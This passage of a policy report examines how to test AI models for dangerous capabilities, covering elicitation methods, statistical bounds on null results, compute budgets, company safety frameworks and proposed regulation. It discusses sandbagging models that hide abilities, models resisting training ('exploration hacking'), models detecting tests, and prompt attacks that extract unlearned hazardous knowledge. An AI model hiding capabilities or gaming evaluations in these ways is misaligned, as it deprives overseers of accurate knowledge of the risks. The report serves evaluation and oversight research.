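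Models that respond similarly to one method of extracting knowledge can respond differently to another. *REBEL* (2026) compared two unlearning treatments on hazardous biology questions. Models given either treatment relearned the material at much the same pace during fine-tuning. But when the researchers instead used prompts that a program had evolved to extract the knowledge, the attack succeeded 60% of the time against one treatment and 33% against the other. On a different dataset, the second treatment was more vulnerable than the first.

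Agreement between very different methods is stronger evidence. One experiment in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* used two models that had been instructed to underperform. Switching off a tiny part of their internal signals, without any training, recovered 85% to 102% of the gap in performance. If that method and fine-tuning reached the same score on a model with unknown ability, the score would probably reflect the model's ability more than the choice of method. Agreement between two training methods would be much less reassuring if both used the same poor demonstrations or the same awkward answer format.

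*Exploration Hacking* argues that developers could make a stronger safety case if even reinforcement learning failed to bring out a dangerous ability, unless the model was resisting the training. More of the same training may not show whether it was. Mahran predicts that if a model still hides an ability after elicitation, putting more resources into that model won't expose it, though a more discerning evaluator might.

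### Handing the model to another team

An outside review is a much less demanding test than an outside attempt to fine-tune the model. METR (2025), for example, reviewed OpenAI's methods for gpt-oss but didn't train the model. A reviewer who only reads the plan can't detect an unlucky training run or a better method that nobody has written down.

Most of the evidence on repeat attempts comes from hacking tests, and from teams that built software around models without retraining them. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes one example: researchers first reported that models solved up to 40% of a set of hacking challenges, and another team then reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks' work.

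Petrov and Volkov, of the non-profit Palisade Research, opened two hacking contests to AI agents, with $7,500 in prizes. For the first, they chose challenges that they expected AI to solve about half the time, based on trials of their own agent. Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. One of those four had taken 17 hours to develop and another about 500, so development time was a poor guide to the result.

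The second contest had 62 challenges. Palisade's three agents solved two, three and five of them, while an outside team's agent solved 20. The three low scores came from one organisation and had a common cause, so they aren't independent confirmation of each other. Palisade hadn't designed its software to deal with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that independent parties need funding to attempt what a developer can't, and that developers should publish their scores as lower bounds, along with the elicitation conditions. Prizes may not be enough to attract the best people. Palisade invited nine start-ups that specialise in AI hacking, and none accepted, although another start-up entered uninvited. Open contests also suit hacking puzzles far better than virology, where inviting strangers to make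 a model more dangerous would be reckless. In virology, the second team must be vetted and work on secure computers.

### Sixty failures in a row

Suppose evaluators give their fine-tuned model 60 independent attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate:

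p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 60 this is about 4.9%. If the true rate were higher, 60 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simpler approximation, 3/n, to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. The approximation works well for n above 30.

| Independent attempts, all failures | Exact bound | 3/n |
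|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.10% |

A success rate at the 4.9% bound would still give an even chance of success within 14 tries to an attacker who can tell when an attempt has worked.

Attempts at the same task are often not independent either. If the 60 attempts were 12 at each of five tasks, and the attempts at each task always succeeded or failed together, the evaluators would have only five independent results, and the bound would be 45%.

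Above all, the calculation covers only sampling error in the model that the evaluators trained. It puts an upper bound on how often that set of weights would succeed on more tasks of the same kind. If the training was unstable or the demonstrations were poor, 3,000 failures would show precisely how rarely a badly trained model succeeds, but would place no limit on what better training could achieve.

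The same formula does apply to training if each trial is a complete training run. If five runs of the same training recipe with different random seeds all fall short of the threshold, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 45% of runs using that recipe would reach it, but this result doesn't cover other recipes.

### How far one null result can shift the odds

In July 2026, Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, worked out how much a clean result should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with some odds that the model is dangerous and updates them:

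new odds = old odds × P(result if dangerous) / P(result if safe).

Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" to mean the most that one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. This limit is different from the ceiling on a model's capability.

How much a fixed set of prompts can show depends on how rare the harm is. Suppose a dangerous model gives harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable model does so for 0.05%. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answers, the odds that the model is dangerous are multiplied by (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77. A reader who began with a 50% belief that the model was dangerous would end at about 44%. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would take the reader from 50% to 7%. Such tests work for common harms but fail for rare ones, so Kaur rejects the view that they are worthless.

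A better procedure helps far more than extra prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that the procedure finds the harm if the model is dangerous, and q₀ the chance that it reports harm if the model is safe. One null result then multiplies the odds by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

In Kaur's illustration, if a procedure with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 raises no alarm, the odds fall by a factor of nine, which lowers a reader's probability from 50% to 10%. If q₀ were 0.85, the procedure would raise an alarm about almost any model, and the absence of one would lower the reader's probability only to 40%.

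Kaur insists that an expert who tries a hundred prompts, each informed by the last, has run only one trial. By the same logic, a whole fine-tuning effort is one trial, even if the final test has thousands of questions.

For a worst-case estimate, a model is "dangerous" if some attacker within the budget could push it over the threshold. If no attacker could, evaluators with the same budget couldn't either, except through luck or a faulty test, so q₀ is close to zero. A null result therefore multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by about 1 − q₁, where q₁ is the probability that the procedure finds an ability that is there. To measure q₁, evaluators have to run the procedure on models known to have the ability. Kaur observes that laboratories routinely build such models but that almost none report the results.

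A few known models give only a rough estimate of q₁. If the procedure succeeds on all k of them, applying the zero-success bound to failures instead of successes gives a 95% lower bound on q₁ of 0.05^(1/k). The table uses this cautious figure for a reader who starts at 50%.

| Known models, all unlocked | Lower bound on q₁ | Chance the model is dangerous after one null result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22% | 44% |
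| 10 | 74% | 21% |
| 29 | 90% | 9% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |

The UK's final auditing game had two sandbagging models, which corresponds to the top row of the table. The known models also have to differ in how they hide the ability, because testing 29 models that hide it the same way is little better than testing one. If the real model can detect that it is being tested and the known ones can't, the measured q₁ will be too high.

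How small the remaining chance should be depends on how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers it 100 times as bad. That regulator should approve a release only if the odds of danger are at most 1 in 100, so from even odds the null result would need a q₁ of 99%. A single fine-tuning effort is unlikely to justify a q₁ that high. Two teams with a q₁ of 90% each would be enough together if one team's failure didn't make the other's more likely. Teams that read the same papers and use the same training software probably don't meet that condition.

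### Ten runs against ninety

Even an excellent evaluation team is one team, and anyone can download published weights. As an illustration, suppose that evaluators make n training runs, attackers make k, and every score comes independently from the same distribution. Each run is then equally likely to be the best of all, so the best is an attacker's with probability

k / (n + k).

If evaluators do ten fine-tuning runs, attackers do ninety, and every run is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best run is an attacker's. This can happen even if the evaluators did nothing wrong, because they had fewer tries.

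The formula doesn't show how far ahead the best attacker would be. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of ninety runs beats the best of ten by about 0.93 standard deviations on average. With a standard deviation of 5 points, that lead is a little under 5 points, and adding it to the invented developer's 58% still leaves the score well short of the 70% threshold. The standard deviation would have to be about 13 points for the average lead to reach the threshold.

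The danger is greater when fine-tuning rarely succeeds. If 2% of runs succeed and the rest fail completely, ten evaluator runs have an 82% chance of missing the ability, and ninety attacker runs have an 84% chance of finding it. The chance that both happen is 68%. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 2% of runs succeed, the evaluators would need 149 failures in a row.

Assuming that evaluators' and attackers' runs come from the same distribution can exaggerate or understate the threat. It exaggerates the threat if the evaluators have better methods, as OpenAI probably did with gpt-oss, or if most attackers run the same public script on the same data, so that ninety runs count as far fewer independent ones. It also exaggerates the threat if attackers have no good test for choosing their best run. It understates the threat if attackers can use methods invented after the evaluation, have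 better data, or start from one another's published weights, so that each improves on the last instead of starting over. For open-weight models, the reasons to expect an understatement grow stronger every year.

METR acknowledges in its guidelines that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week. It doesn't ask evaluators to rule this out, only to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. That standard is reasonable for a model the developer can still withdraw, but too weak for one whose weights are about to become public.

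### Margins in effort and in score

Evaluators can leave room for different kinds of error by spending more than the attacker would or by requiring the score to be well below the threshold.

Spending ten times the attacker's assumed budget helps if that assumption was too low, if computing becomes cheaper, or if the score was still rising. In the earlier example of two curves that fitted the same three scores, a developer worried about an attacker with $100,000 could spend $1 million and find out which curve was right without a forecast. But extra spending can't make up for bad demonstrations or a missing method.

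A margin of 12 points in the score allows for unlucky questions, an unlucky run and modest improvements in method, whatever their cause, but it is too small to cover a large underestimate. The hacking score that went from 40% to 92% would have required a margin of 52 points. The tougher Qwen model's score rose by 37 points between 64 steps and 512, so in that case an eightfold margin in effort would have revealed a gain too large for the 12-point margin to cover.

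The cost of a tenfold effort depends on the case. For the protein models, it would raise the highest recovery cost from $79 to $790, so evaluators have little excuse for leaving it out. For the attacker OpenAI assumed, it would mean spending at least $10 million on computing, and a developer might reasonably spend some of that money on a second team instead.

Nobody has good data on how large a score margin should be. METR has outlined research that could help set one. In its 2024 guidelines, it also proposes checking estimates by having another team try to beat the evaluators' score, and by later comparing the model's projected performance with its actual performance. Such comparisons across many models would show how far past estimates fell short. A vetted team could start with gpt-oss, since its weights are public and OpenAI has published the scores to beat.

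## What do current rules require, and what would an approval decision need?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both plan for dangerous-capability tests in their current safety policies, but neither company specifies how much compute, data, staff or time to use in eliciting a model's capabilities. Laws in the EU and California build on policies like these. An approval decision on a more capable model would need an explicit effort budget. It would be better to set this budget as a multiple of the attacker's budget than as a fixed sum or a share of training compute, though the multiple is the hardest of the three to determine.

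### What the companies promise

The policy Anthropic adopted in September 2023 required evaluators to use 1% of compute for elicitation. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped this rule in October 2024 and asked evaluators to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on.

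The 1% rule hadn't ensured careful testing anyway, because a team can use the required compute and still leave out a technique that takes almost no extra effort. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) describes a review of the first year, which found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six so that teams wouldn't have to rush elicitation.

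The version of Anthropic's policy in force since July 2026 sets no elicitation budget. Anthropic promises to "put significant effort into investigating" the case that its models are dangerous, but doesn't specify how much compute, data, staff or fine-tuning access the investigators will get. It is more specific about reporting. It will publish a risk report every three to six months, and it asks outside reviewers, when it uses them, to comment within 30 days. The reviewers' job is to assess the report, which is a much smaller task than trying to outperform the company's own fine-tuning.

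Anthropic's policy does describe a serious attacker in a footnote on its threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from top universities. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a similar, seven-figure budget for gpt-oss. But Anthropic uses its description to define the danger and doesn't ask its evaluators to match those resources.

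Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists more of the methods used to elicit a model's capabilities. Evaluators try to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations", where scaffolding is software built around the model. The list doesn't mention fine-tuning, although "other augmentations" could include it, and the framework doesn't specify how much of each method to use. The company accepts that other actors may put far more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, so it uses conservative evaluations and "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model becomes dangerous. An outsider can't judge whether the alert comes early enough without knowing how much effort went into the tests.

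Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches none of the capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for further development or release. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgment with little external accountability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI plans to run tests that take few resources often and more rigorous "deep dives" less often. It lists sandbagging as a research category, meaning that it is still developing its threat models and elicitation techniques for it.

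The policy closest to a usable budget rule, mentioned in the first section, has evaluators extrapolate from their own resources to those of the relevant threat actors. This at least ties the test to the threat actors' budget. Extrapolating costs less than running the test at that budget, but it is much less reliable. A team that spends $100,000 and extrapolates to $1 million could find that its scores fit both a safe ceiling and a dangerous one, like the hypothetical developer with three measurements.

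Other companies promise less. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that only seven of twelve company policies covered capability elicitation. The policies from Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia did not.

The most detailed assessment of these policies is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), in which researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% on analysing and evaluating risk, which includes thresholds and safety margins.

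The researchers found many elements missing or under-specified, and criticise phrases such as "as appropriate" for leaving the decision to the company. Google DeepMind's phrase "appropriate scaffolding", from a later document, has the same problem. The scores measure only companies' commitments, and a company may do more than it promises, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What the law adds

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified risk-management criteria, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. Company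 frameworks helped to shape these laws and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, New York's RAISE Act as well.

Fining a company for breaking its own policy gives it a reason to keep the policy vague. If a developer promises to spend 1% of compute on elicitation and spends 0.8%, anyone with the records can prove the violation, but it is hard to prove that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" effort. A legal minimum would remove this incentive, because a company could no longer reduce its exposure by promising less. In its June 2026 proposal for federal law, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic argued that transparency alone was no longer enough and called for a bigger government role.

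### Three ways to set the budget

Suppose a regulator adopts Anthropic's old figure, interprets it as 1% of the model's training compute, and applies it to a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The evaluators would then have 10^24 FLOP. At the 34% utilisation and $4 hourly price used earlier for the protein models, that is about 830,000 H100-hours and costs $3.3 million. It would take 34 days on 1,024 chips.

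That budget would pay for about 180 runs of the size estimated earlier for restoring Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking knowledge, enough to try several methods and repeat the promising ones. Whether 1% is the right rule depends on the budgets it would set for other models. The table compares it with a fixed $1 million and with ten times the budget of an attacker who has $1 million. Percentages are shares of the cost of the original training run at the same prices.

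| Training run | Cost of the run | Fixed sum | 1% of training compute | Ten times the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $33 million | $1 million (3%) | $330,000 | $10 million (30%) |
| 10^26 FLOP | $330 million | $1 million (0.3%) | $3.3 million | $10 million (3%) |
| 10^27 FLOP | $3.3 billion | $1 million (0.03%) | $33 million | $10 million (0.3%) |

A fixed dollar budget is the easiest requirement to write into law and to check, but it buys less fine-tuning as models grow. If developers keep increasing parameters and training tokens at the same rate, a model trained with ten times the compute will have about three times as many parameters. Each token of fine-tuning will then cost about three times as much, so $1 million will buy about a third as many tokens.

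A fine-tuning budget set as a share of training compute grows with the model, and an auditor can check it against the developer's logs. It also requires the least compute from developers with the smallest training runs. But attackers don't set their budgets as a share of training compute. For the model trained with 10^25 FLOP, 1% is a third of the compute available to the attacker in the example. A 1% budget matches that attacker's at about 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and reaches ten times the attacker's only at about 3 × 10^26.

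It also sets an easier test for a developer that reaches a given ability with less training compute. A model trained on a stronger model's answers may need little compute of its own, and fine-tuning with 1% of that amount could be a trivial test of a capable model. The same goes for METR's hypothetical biology start-up, which would spend far less on retraining gpt-oss than OpenAI spent on building it.

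A multiple of the attacker's budget avoids both problems. Evaluators and attackers pay roughly the same price per token, so a tenfold advantage in compute stays tenfold whatever the model's size or the price of chips, as long as someone keeps the estimate of the attacker up to date. But the required budget depends on which attacker the regulator chooses. Ten times the budget would be $10 million for a team with $1 million, and tens of millions for Anthropic's well-resourced team. For the largest models, an attacker multiple can also give evaluators less than a share of compute would. For the 10^27 run, 1% comes to $33 million, compared with $10 million for ten times the smaller team's budget, so a regulator could reasonably require whichever figure is larger.

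The budget also has to cover data and expert time, because a developer could comply with a rule written in FLOP by using a lot of compute to train on bad data. A budget in money, with separate minimums for expert time and the number of methods tried, would be harder to satisfy this way but also harder to audit.

None of this works well for harm the model might do on its own initiative, because there is no attacker whose budget the regulator could multiply. Google DeepMind has a partial answer for one relevant ability, speeding up AI research. It doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own progress in speeding up that research as evidence of what its models can do. This reasoning works for research the company wants done, but it provides little evidence about an ability that nobody uses at work or that a model is hiding.

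### Approving a model that does not exist yet

An approval to train a successor has to allow for the successor's own improvement as well as for attackers. Anthropic's first policy addressed this by requiring a 6× scaling buffer between the tested model and the danger threshold. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that tests in one domain hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that it couldn't confidently predict one with its techniques. It replaced the figure with informal estimates of how more scaling and research would change the results.

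The invented developer's case shows why the regulator needs such predictions. Its model scores 58%, and the threshold is 70%. If scores rise by 8 points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute, a successor with six times the compute would gain about 6.2 points and reach 64.2%. Approval would require good evidence that attackers could add less than 5.8 points. If the trend were 12 points per tenfold increase, the successor would gain 9.3 points, and attackers could add only 2.7. The approval therefore depends on estimates of both the compute trend and the points attackers could add. Anthropic gave up on making one of them precise.

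Who bears the burden of proof matters as much as the numbers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal test results, it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities in its Astra model. Under this standard, doubt counts against the model, and the developer has to do enough elicitation to remove that doubt. If a regulator had to prove that a model was dangerous before stopping it, weak elicitation would favour the developer.

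Anthropic has circulated proposals of both kinds. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a draft bill that the company pitched to Congress and that leaked in October 2026. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A worst-case capability estimate would rarely support such a case, because it concerns what somebody could do with the model later.

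### Amodei's proposal

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive published something much stronger. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, but wants to slow it enough to proceed safely. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles for companies at or near the frontier:

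- Developers assess the risks before they start training a new frontier model, before they use it internally, and before they release it.
- A government body or a licensed third party tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with access close to an employee's.
- After training a much stronger model, a company waits perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
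- Safety and security standards rise with capability, and the authorities can stop a model that doesn't meet them.

This covers time and access, which the company policies mostly do not specify. None of the principles, as Mynavi News lists them, sets an amount of compute, data or expert labour for the tests, so a regulator would still have to set those amounts.

The proposed wait is long enough for the 1% budget. Training on 1,024 chips would take 34 days, leaving 26 days of a 60-day wait for preparation and analysis. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own models. To use the same budget in that time, evaluators would need about 2,460 chips running continuously.

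More chips can't speed up every part of the work. If reading the failures, fixing the data and retraining take a week per round, 14 days allow two rounds and 60 days allow eight. According to Tech Trenches, METR spent 78 days inside Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, studying how fast the company's AI was improving. That was a different kind of assessment, but one that long would fit into a 90-day wait and not a 60-day one.

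Evaluators could save time by preparing before the wait begins. Google DeepMind already runs its risk process on various checkpoints of a model. A team could use those checkpoints, or the previous model, to build its data and tools, and then use the wait mainly for the final runs. The final runs still have to use the finished model, because a method tuned on the previous model may work poorly on the new one.

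### Too weak, or too easy to evade

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposed wait in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The short delay is a strong objection if the purpose is to slow AI progress overall, but it matters less for testing, because even one 60-day wait would be far longer than the 14 business days OpenAI allowed for acting on METR's advice.

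In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that the tests and audits will effectively constrain companies. The major labs already test their models, and Mowshowitz can't see how to specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps a separate policy of its own. Mowshowitz also reports that evaluators inside the labs aren't getting the full employee-like access that the companies promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

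A stated effort budget would help with some of this, because an inspector can check computer logs to see whether a company ran 180 training runs or three, without judging whether its report sounds honest. The inspector can't tell from the logs whether the demonstrations were good, so they also need access to the data and help from someone who understands it.

Tech Trenches makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's voluntary steps. Only Anthropic's documents show when it had planned to start training its next model, and Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a different law with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Someone would still have to decide which models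 are too powerful, and that decision would face the same problem of under-elicitation.

### What stricter tests would cost

The most obvious drawback of requiring approval is delay. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, mocked earlier plans for testing models before release as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he points out that American regulators of drugs and aircraft can take years to approve a product, and predicts that China would win.

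The worry about queues is reasonable, because one testing team with 1,024 chips could complete only about ten of the 34-day tests a year. If five developers each submitted three models a year, the backlog would grow by about five models a year. This is a reason to fund more than one team, which would also give the regulator independent attempts to compare.

Companies can fall behind competitors by delaying a release. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei thought Anthropic had lost much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. A rule that applied to every frontier developer would reduce this competitive disadvantage, except against developers in countries that didn't adopt it.

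The tests also create dangerous models, which is a less familiar drawback. Five runs with twenty saved checkpoints each leave a hundred copies, some trained to be as good as possible at hacking or virology. If the developer trained only adapters, each copy can be small enough to email. An adapter with 10 million parameters at 16 bits each takes up 20 megabytes. If the model is open-weight, someone who stole the adapter could download the rest.

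Evaluators therefore have to secure a model as if it exceeds the threshold, before they know whether it does. Such security is already a concern in ordinary development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the growing risks of capable systems, including an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News. Deleting weaker checkpoints after testing and having outside teams work on the developer's own secure machines would both reduce the risk.

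These demands could also entrench the largest companies. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, quotes Sacks calling Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because big labs can absorb fixed costs that would ruin companies making many small custom models. The plan applies to developers at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most of those companies but cover a challenger approaching the frontier. That challenger could face a proportionally larger burden than the biggest labs. In the table, fine-tuning with ten times the attacker's budget adds 30% to the cost of a 10^25 run and 0.3% to the cost of a 10^27 run.

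Exempting small developers completely would leave a gap, since a small model can be dangerous too, particularly if anyone can download and modify it. It would be better for the government to pay for tests at companies below a certain size and charge the largest developers a share of their training costs. Anthropic also suggests letting one analysis cover a broad category of models. One fine-tuning test could reasonably cover several versions built on the same base model, as long as later training hadn't added much knowledge of the dangerous subject to any of them.
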